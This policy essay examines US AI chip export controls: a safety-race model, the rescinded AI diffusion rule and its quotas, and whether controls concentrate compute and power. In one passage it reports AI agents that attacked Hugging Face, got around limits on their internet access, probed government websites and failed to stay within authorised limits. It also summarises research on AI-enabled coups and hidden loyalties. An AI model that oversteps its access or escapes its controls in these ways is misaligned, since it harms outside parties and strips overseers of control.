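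A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if the other team does, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − d. It will do this if:

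s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e

The leader therefore chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. At that level, the follower expects a payoff of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 if it lets the leader win, and it can't get more by undercutting the leader's safety. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could expect 0.3 by letting the leader win but almost 0.4 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, so it would undercut the leader and win the race.

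The table shows what happens to the leader's safety if chip controls change the lead, the enmity or both.

| Effect of the controls | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Lead doubles | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Enmity doubles | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Both double | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Lead triples, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 |

The controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase the enmity. If they double both, safety stays the same. The worst case is a temporary lead and lasting enmity. If China caught up by making its own chips and the lead fell back to 0.1, but enmity stayed at 0.8, the leader's safety would be 0.125, half its level before the controls.

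The authors cap enmity at 1, which limits how much harm it can do here. From a starting point of 0.4, it can grow at most 2.5-fold, so a control that made the lead more than 2.5 times as large would always help. Above 1, a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, a possibility the authors mention but leave out.

Every team in the model has the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. The result depends on how much the follower minds losing to the leader, so in this model the Chinese reaction to a chip ban matters more than American feelings about China. Chinese hostility is therefore a serious drawback of the controls, even if American policy is otherwise calm and defensive.

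The model makes the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, only the winner's safety matters, and a disaster is equally bad for all. It also assumes that teams can always trade safety for speed, and that they settle directly on stable choices instead of learning as they go. It treats lead and enmity as independent, although a bigger lead may frighten the follower and so raise enmity. Nobody can convert a seven-month gap between models into a value of d, or measure Beijing's enmity, so the model shows which comparison matters but not which side of it the real controls fall on.

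### The nearest rival may be American

In the model, the leader's safety depends on its distance from the second-ranked team. If that team is another American company, holding back China doesn't increase that distance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can all buy Nvidia's best chips, and each can lose customers and staff to the others. The controls may even help the runner-up by leaving more chips for it to buy.

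Removing Chinese teams from the race would still lower the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with five teams, 53% with three and 42% with two. This is the model's best support for the claim that a rival without chips cannot race. But the controls have so far left Chinese developers months behind but still competing, and the risk is high even with two teams.

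The model's most surprising result is that the risk in the same two-team example falls from 42% to zero when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A trailing team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out exactly how much safety to give up. Real developers will never be that ignorant, but the result suggests a drawback to the constant public estimates of how many months China is behind.

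### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote the lead-time argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it develops more dangerous models. The old version promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

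This supports one half of the argument, since a leading developer thinks it needs a lead before it can stop. But the chip controls may contribute little to such a lead, because a competitor can also be American. If OpenAI is close behind, Anthropic has no significant lead, however few chips China has. The policy also leaves Anthropic to judge when a lead is significant.

Several companies did slow down later that year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most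 capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

These pauses show that leading developers can stop for a while, but they are weak evidence that a lead makes them do so. OpenAI paused because its systems had got out of control. Its first pause also came within weeks of Kimi K3, the Chinese model that had made the American lead look smaller, which would be odd timing if a comfortable lead were the main thing that allowed a pause. But a country that is several months ahead would lose little by pausing for a few weeks. A six-month pause would be a much better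 test, and no company has tried one.

Amodei, who had long wanted tighter chip controls, called for more lasting measures in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment. The evaluators would not slow anyone down by themselves, and the other two steps need rivals to act together. So even Anthropic, the company that has argued hardest for a lead over China, did not offer to give up any of a lead by slowing down on its own.

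The government would largely decide whether to spend the country's lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. In September 2026 Donald Trump insisted that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Later that month, according to CBS News and the Associated Press, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A president who accepted the lead-time argument could have cited the same lead as a reason to slow down.

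## The AI diffusion rule: quotas for most of the world, and their withdrawal

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule meant to keep the United States ahead of other countries in AI. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but listed exceptions. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

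The earlier controls kept even small numbers of chips from China because BIS thought an army could use them. The diffusion rule dealt with large numbers of chips going everywhere else. BIS worried about Chinese subsidiaries buying chips abroad and about large clusters outside the United States, even in allied countries, because each one gave thieves another target. But it wanted foreign companies to have enough chips to find uses for AI that American companies would miss, so it set quotas instead of a ban.

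### Three groups of countries

Eighteen allies kept nearly unrestricted access: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company there could buy any number of chips without a licence if its headquarters and ultimate parent were also in one of the eighteen or the United States. The company had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a leading model. BIS asked to see the certificate only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

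For China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, nothing changed. BIS went on presuming that it would refuse.

That left more than a hundred countries in the middle, among them India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Poland and the Gulf states. Each would get a quota of 790 million TPP to last through 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS would presume approval for buyers in a country until it had used up its quota, and would then refuse. BIS could double the quota for a country whose government promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests.

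| Limit | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Quota for one middle-tier country through 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same quota doubled by agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One approved local company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

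BIS set the quota in total processing performance (TPP), so newer, more powerful chips used it up faster. India and Luxembourg got the same quota, enough for around 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips of 2024. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted toward it. The quota covered only chips in the strictest performance tier, so a country could have bought any number of H20s without using any of it.

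### Small orders

A buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These orders did not count towards the national quota, because BIS counted only the chips it had licensed. The exemption was meant for universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. BIS said the amount was well below what the most advanced models needed.

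That was true, but a buyer with 1,700 H100s could still have matched the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about ten weeks.

Smugglers could also have exploited the exemption. Thirty front companies, each importing its full allowance, could have brought in 51,000 H100s in one year, more than their country's entire quota for three. BIS anticipated some of this and required the seller to ship directly to the owner of the chips, without a distributor. The seller also had to collect a signed statement that the buyer was within its limit, and to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. These checks would have produced a paper trail, but a front company could have signed a false statement.

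### Approved companies could have far more

A company that wanted a big data centre in a middle-tier country could apply to become a validated end user, meaning BIS would vet it in advance and it would not need a separate licence for each shipment. BIS offered two types of validated end user status.

Companies from almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply for the national version, which covered data centres in one country. Each approved company got its own allowance, which rose every quarter until it reached about 320,000 H100s in 2027, more than six times the quota for the whole country. Several approved companies could operate in the same country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, none of these chips counted towards the national quota. So the quota of 50,000 chips per country, which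 dominated the public argument, limited only buyers without this status.

BIS set the allowances to keep an approved company's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size BIS expected the most advanced models to need. The government does not usually put a number on the lead it wants.

To win approval, a company had to meet a long list of conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in a supplement to the regulations. Its government first had to reach an arrangement with the US government. Its server halls could not have windows, and guards had to patrol them around the clock unless an alarm system brought a response within 15 minutes. The company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. It also had to report its chips twice a year and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for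 China's government or army.

Some conditions were meant to prevent the theft of models. If a connection could carry a leading model's parameters out of the building within six months, the company had to restrict it to a tightly defined interface. For a one-terabyte model, that covers any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, a speed below that of most home internet lines.

These conditions help explain the quotas. BIS wrote that it expected the quotas to encourage companies to qualify for validated status. The rule limited access to chips to promote security, and a country that accepted American terms could have built almost as much computing capacity as it was likely to want.

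### A cloud company with a million chips

The universal version of the status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, especially the big American cloud firms. One approval would let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but it limited where they could put their computing power. An American company had to keep at least half of it in the United States. It could put at most a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and at most 7% in any one middle-tier country.

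Suppose such a company owns a million H100s.

| Location | Share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 50% | At most 500,000 |
| All middle-tier countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-tier country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

A US company with a million chips could put at most 70,000 (7%) in any one middle-tier country and 250,000 (25%) in all of them combined, so it would need at least four such countries to reach the combined limit. If it reached that limit, it could put no more than another 250,000 in allied countries, because it would have to keep half its chips in the United States. To put 100,000 chips in Malaysia, it would need to own about 1.43 million in all. A German company with a million chips would face the same 7% and 25% limits but would not have to keep any chips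 in the United States.

The percentage limits favoured the largest firms. A cloud company with 100,000 chips could put only 7,000 in Malaysia, however good its security, while a competitor with a million chips could put 70,000 there.

### The control on models

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the parameters of a trained model. An AI company would need a licence to send weights abroad if it had kept them private and had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. BIS did not restrict smaller models because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers had their own.

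BIS would by default refuse such licences for any destination outside the 18 allies. A company from the United States or an allied country could still store its own model in most other countries if the data centre met the security conditions. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, which in practice meant nearly every large model outside China.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models weaker than the best private ones. It concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", because small research groups could use open models to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies could use them to build products such as translation tools. Developers could also retrain a published model without triggering the control, as long as the extra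 training stayed within 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

The exemption also meant that a private model needed no licence if its training had used less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. Guarding such a model would have been pointless, because a thief could download a better one. As open models improved, the control would therefore have applied only to private models still ahead of them. By the summer of 2026 the best open models trailed the leading private ones by roughly four to seven months, so the control would have protected a leading model for about that long.

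But under the exemption, a company could publish its best model for the entire world without a licence, even though it would need one to send the same model to a single Polish customer and should expect to be refused. The supplement on validated end users explicitly stated that its conditions did not prevent intentional publication.

### What the rule said about misuse

The controls of 2022 to 2024 had hardly mentioned terrorists or other private groups, but the diffusion rule discussed them prominently. It cited an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction" and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. One example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help untrained people design a weapon cheaply. The rule's stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from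 "malicious state and non-state actors".

The control on model weights is the part of the rule that best fits this purpose. BIS pointed out that a terrorist group that obtained a leading model's weights even once could keep the model's abilities permanently, and that nobody could easily stop further copies. The rule addressed that danger directly by requiring companies to guard the weights. But it put no new limits on using a model through its developer's own service, so it would not have hindered the hackers who later misused Claude.

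Of the rule's parts, the chip quotas were the least suited to preventing misuse. BIS wrote that models trained with 10^26 operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier. Yet 50,000 H100s running together could perform that many operations in about ten weeks at a third of their top speed, so a country well within its quota could have trained such a model. The rule relied on other restrictions to prevent this, such as barring validated companies from training these models outside the United States and the 18 allies without permission. The quotas were much better suited to preserving a lead, because leading developers would have moved on to larger clusters by the time a country trained such a model.

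BIS did connect that lead with safety. It made the lead-time argument that spreading AI in stages would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop protections before the largest clusters and most advanced models spread. But the rule did not require anyone to use the time that way. It set standards for how data centres guarded models, but none for how carefully developers tested them.

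### Who fought over it

Anthropic supported the rule in an April 2025 submission to BIS, but asked BIS to lower the limit on small orders, which it thought smugglers would exploit, and to ease access for middle-tier countries with good security. Lennart Heim and other analysts at RAND saw the rule as a way to use American control of chips to spread security standards while keeping the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which had pressed for tighter chip controls, also supported it.

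Nvidia called the rule misguided and denied that it would improve security. Oracle, which was planning large data centres abroad, warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese companies. Microsoft accepted the security conditions but wanted the government to drop the numerical limits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had sent 120 countries a message that they "couldn't necessarily count on us to provide the AI they want and need", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

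All these companies had money at stake. Nvidia would have lost sales, and the cloud firms would have had less freedom to choose where to build. Anthropic, which sells access to its models and does not export chips, had much less to lose from quotas and could have gained if foreign competitors found it harder to build large clusters.

The European Commission objected that the rule divided the European Union. Ten of its 27 members were on the list of allies, while others, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, had quotas. A company in Warsaw would have faced limits that a competitor in Berlin did not, even though both operate in the EU's single market. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Poland's government had reason to question being left off the list, since the country belongs to NATO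 and hosts American troops.

BIS said it chose the countries on the list based on whether their governments had measures against diversion and whether their companies would use AI to advance shared security interests, not on friendship. These criteria explain little, because the rule did not say how any particular country had failed to meet them.

The quotas would have offended most countries more than they limited them. If 120 countries had each bought 50,000 H100s, they would have owned six million, more than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's figures. But by Epoch's count of where chips went, all countries other than the United States and China, including US allies, shared only about 18% of the computing power added since 2022. The quotas would have limited only a few ambitious countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and perhaps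 Malaysia and India. BIS could have set limits for just those countries and avoided a dispute with the rest, though singling them out would have caused a different dispute.

### Would Huawei have filled the gap?

Nvidia and AMD argued that countries short of American chips would turn to China. If so, the rule would have been self-defeating, because those countries would have obtained the computing power anyway, without the American security conditions.

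Huawei needed spare chips to fill the gap. In June 2025, a month after BIS withdrew the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. If Huawei had exported every one, and each had equalled an H100, they would have filled four national quotas. The 800,000 chips that Epoch AI later estimated would have filled only 16.

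Huawei's customers in China also wanted every chip it could make, and the prices Chinese companies paid for H20s suggest the country had no surplus. Any Ascend chip that Huawei shipped to Malaysia would have left one fewer for Chinese developers, a result that someone who mainly wants to slow Chinese AI might welcome.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, because Huawei did not have to supply a whole country to gain a foothold. A few thousand chips at a subsidised price could have won it a government project and a group of engineers who knew its software. On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, equivalent to about 6% of its quota. Her office withdrew the statement the next day. BIS had already dropped the quotas by then, so they can't have been the only reason for Malaysia's interest.

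Smith's argument about trust doesn't depend on Huawei's output. BIS had set no quotas for the years after 2027, and a government planning a data centre to last 15 years might well have wanted a second supplier in case US policy changed. This is a real drawback of quotas, but it would have taken years to appear, and Epoch expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia until at least 2028. On the evidence available in May 2025, the claim that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap during the quota period was wrong.

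### May 2025: withdrawn, with a warning about Huawei

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, and Kessler told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) dates the announcement to 12 May. That week Donald Trump was visiting the Gulf, where his hosts wanted far more chips than the quotas allowed.

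The older controls stayed in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS also issued new guidance aimed at China.

One document warned companies everywhere about Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. US rules forbid people to deal in goods they know were made or shipped in violation of export controls. BIS thought these chips had probably been made in violation, and the TSMC dies inside the 910C were some evidence of this. According to Wiley Rein, the warning also covered any other chip above BIS's performance thresholds that a Chinese company had designed, wherever it was made. A data centre in Malaysia that installed Ascends therefore risked US penalties.

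The guidance is hard to reconcile with the case against the quotas. Critics had said that countries denied American chips would buy Huawei's instead. The administration removed the limits on American chips and, in the same week, threatened those who bought Huawei's. If the threat worked, it would also have worked with the quotas in place.

In a second document, BIS said that exporters should treat it as a warning sign if a data centre planned to use its chips to train AI models for a company based in China or another embargoed country, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A foreign company that did such training could end up on the Entity List. This was a policy statement, not a general ban, so Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad for ordinary commercial work. In a third document, BIS advised exporters on how to spot diversion.

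According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the administration gave three main reasons for dropping the rule: it burdened companies, offended countries by demoting them to "second-tier" status, and would have "stifled American innovation". The Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that Kessler promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

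The administration did not include misuse among these reasons, except to the extent that keeping AI from adversaries covers misuse by hostile states. It did not dispute that leading models could help non-experts make weapons, or argue that the rule would have failed to prevent this. It also announced no replacement for the control on model weights, the part of the rule most relevant to terrorists. Few people pressed it to explain, because most of the public debate had been about chips and markets.

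### Eighteen months on the books

BIS promised a replacement, but for 18 months it neither issued one nor formally repealed the rule. CustomsMobile still showed the limits on cloud companies when it last checked for changes, on 26 August 2026. An exporter who read the regulations would have found a worldwide licence requirement and had to trust the government's promise not to enforce it.

BIS removed the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the removal as formalising the decision of May 2025. BIS states in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

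Morrison Foerster reports that BIS restored the older licence requirements by country group after the worldwide requirement ended. BIS later added five countries to those requirements because of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. All five had been in the diffusion rule's middle tier, so large orders there would have needed licences from 15 May 2025. In the 18 months between that date and the additions, a local company in Malaysia or Singapore could import any number of the best chips without a BIS licence.

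Enforcing the diffusion rule might have stopped some of the smuggling through those countries, but how much is unknown. Smugglers could have split their purchases into small orders or lied on licence applications. The rule would also have come too late to stop much of the known smuggling. The Supermicro servers that prosecutors traced to China went there in April and May 2025, and the rule would not have applied for most of that period.

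## Whether chip controls concentrate power

The diffusion rule never took effect, but critics still worry that chip controls leave too much of the world's computing power in too few hands. Power could become concentrated in three ways. A few countries could hold most of the compute, so that everyone else depends on their permission. A few firms could hold most of it, wherever they are. Or, in a government that controls the strongest AI systems, a president or a small group of officials could use those systems to get around the courts, the legislature and the staff who would normally stop them. These kinds of concentration can change independently. For example, an American company that ships chips to a monarchy spreads compute among countries but may strengthen a ruler who faces few checks at home.

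### Where the chips are and who owns them

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, measure a country's control over AI compute at three levels: how much of it is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. They surveyed nine large public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, these providers had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running models, not to training them. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in a cloud region, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

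Counting regions makes Europe look much stronger than it is, because a region can be large or small.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 26 | 22 | 27 |
| Share of the world's AI cluster performance, 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Under 5% |

The Chinese and American shares of performance come from Epoch AI. The European share comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper.

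In the survey, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own cloud firms. The survey left out smaller local providers, so it probably understates what some countries own. But the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

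Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent some of it to other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much compute each leading American developer used in December 2025.

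| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, which is a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, or a little over a quarter of the larger total that Epoch AI's ownership figures imply. On either count, most AI compute goes to other work, although Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

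### How controls could add to this

The controls directly reduce China's share of the world's AI compute and let other buyers take the scarce chips China would have bought. As a rough calculation, suppose Chinese companies had owned 15% of that compute at the end of 2025 instead of about 5%, with the difference coming proportionally from all other owners. The five big American owners would still have held about 64%. Since 15% is a generous guess at China's share without the controls, the controls may have added a few percentage points to the five firms' share, but they did not create the firms' dominance.

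The diffusion rule would have gone further, because a local company could have built far beyond its country's quota only after its government had reached an arrangement with Washington. A government in a hurry would have found it easier to invite Microsoft or Amazon to build under their own approvals, but the data centres would then have belonged to an American company. Egan argues that the quotas, though withdrawn, showed other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute.

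Controls can also turn cloud companies into gatekeepers. The January 2026 policy on H200s already requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that cloud providers should help manage the risks of the large training runs they host, and should report their biggest data centres and jobs to the government.

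*The Compute Hierarchy*, a paper from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS Group, explains why outsiders might dislike this. It borrows two ideas from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Whoever runs a hub that others need can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut people off from it (the chokepoint effect). A rule that makes cloud companies check their customers strengthens both powers. It probably also favours large companies, which can spread the cost of a compliance department over more chips, though this is an inference, not a measured effect.

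### What would have happened without controls

Companies in countries allied with the US could buy as many chips as they liked, so export controls can't explain why those countries have so little known AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported across Europe appear to contain less compute combined than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

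Delays in getting data centres running may help explain why allies with unrestricted access to chips have so few of them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and found that the time it took to get the site running mattered most. In the United States, a year's delay cut the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity cut it by about $441 million. They estimate that a typical project takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They call their conclusions tentative because much of the industry's data is private.

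Money explains even more of the concentration. The biggest American technology companies plan to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the same paper. At $25,000 per H100, filling one country's quota under the diffusion rule would have cost about $1.25 billion for the chips alone. The think tank CNAS tracks government-backed AI projects in its Sovereign AI Index. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's disclosed investment rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre to serve African researchers. The whole grant would buy fewer than 170 H100s. Private companies can spend more than universities and governments, but in most countries buyers would have run out of money long before they reached the quota.

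Large firms also have more use for the chips. Google and Meta use AI to choose advertisements and recommend content to their existing users, as Epoch AI points out, while a newcomer would have to find customers first. Capital, electricity and demand can therefore account for most of the concentration among firms and among friendly countries. Controls matter much more for China and the few other countries with enough money and electricity to build on a large scale, such as the Gulf states.

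### The view from outside the alliance

Vili Lehdonvirta has compared countries that control compute with oil producers, which have had an outsized influence on world affairs. The comparison is imperfect because an oil embargo has effects within weeks, while a data centre can run for years on the chips it has. A country cut off from new chips therefore falls behind gradually.

*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one project in January 2023. A separate CNAS article (2026) attributes a significant part of this interest to unease about American policy. Countries are preparing for the possibility that Washington will change the rules, restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. But governments also want to protect sensitive data, create jobs and have models that work well in their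 own languages, so the 184 projects can't all be counted as reactions to export controls. The busiest six months were the second half of 2025, after Washington had dropped the quotas, which could reflect a lasting fear of American rules or simply the AI boom.

Many governments have ambitions for these projects, but so far the compute is less widely spread. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, some of which is only planned. CNAS also found that Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies therefore often depends on an American chip company, whose exports BIS can restrict.

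A consortium led by South Korea's SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model, on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s, partly to reduce the country's reliance on foreign models. Under the diffusion rule's exemption for small orders, a buyer in India or Brazil could have imported that many H200s in a year. The quotas would have let such countries build respectable national models like A.X K1 but would have made it hard for them to compete with the leading developers. Egan openly recommends this kind of division, with the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies and less powerful computing for everyone else.

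American companies also sell "sovereign" AI packages that give buyers more control over where their data goes and how models run. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and, according to CIO Dive, concluded that buyers gain some real control but will "remain structurally dependent" on the sellers. Some countries spread the risk by also using Chinese technology. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates build on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which give these countries a second supplier but still leave them dependent on foreign technology.

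### Fewer developers, fewer checks

Some people who worry about AI safety would prefer to have only a few leading developers. As the Carnegie Endowment described their reasoning in 2024, US exports of large clusters and leading models could turn a race between two countries into a race among three, four or more, leaving each less time for testing. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the risk of disaster also rises as teams are added. Belfield argues that training the most advanced models costs so much that international oversight could focus on five to ten companies. Inspectors could realistically visit that many, and ten companies could agree on a common rule more easily than a hundred could.

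The drawback is that having fewer developers also leaves fewer people able to stop an abuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a state has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check. Davidson and his colleagues worry about systems built to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI. Of these, chip controls mainly affect exclusive access.

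The controls have not given any one American developer exclusive access. On Epoch's central estimates, OpenAI used less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five. If one company helped its chief executive or a president to seize power, the others could use their own strong systems to notice and resist. But all five are in the United States, so its government could pressure them all at once. Strong Chinese AI might limit what Washington could do abroad, but it would probably do little to protect American voters from their own government.

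The danger would be greater if the government merged the leading companies into one project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Belfield favours a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies, which he thinks could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by big technology companies or a single state. Chip controls make such a project easier to set up by keeping most of the necessary chips in a few friendly countries, though they don't require one.

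Chip counts and ownership records show, with wide margins of error, how much compute each country and company has. The comparison with allies is decent evidence that controls caused only part of the concentration. But data can't settle whether the concentration is dangerous, because that depends on whom one trusts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to lead because they expect authoritarian governments to use AI for repression and to hide failures that could cause catastrophic accidents. Someone who fears that an elected American president could misuse the same systems will find an American lead less reassuring. A government in Africa or South America may not want to rely on either superpower.

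### Belfield's chip agreement

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let countries earn access to chips. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state unless an international AI agency had found that the state complied with agreed safeguards. Those safeguards would build on national rules for the largest training runs, such as notifying the government in advance, assessing the risks, protecting the model from theft and letting outsiders test it. A state that failed could regain access by complying. Belfield models the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't accept international inspection.

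The agreement would grow out of the existing controls in four stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Companies would then document every transfer, and auditors would make random checks. Next, manufacturers would build security features into the chips, perhaps including a way to verify their location. To check location, a trusted computer would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. In the last stage, members would withhold chips from states outside the system.

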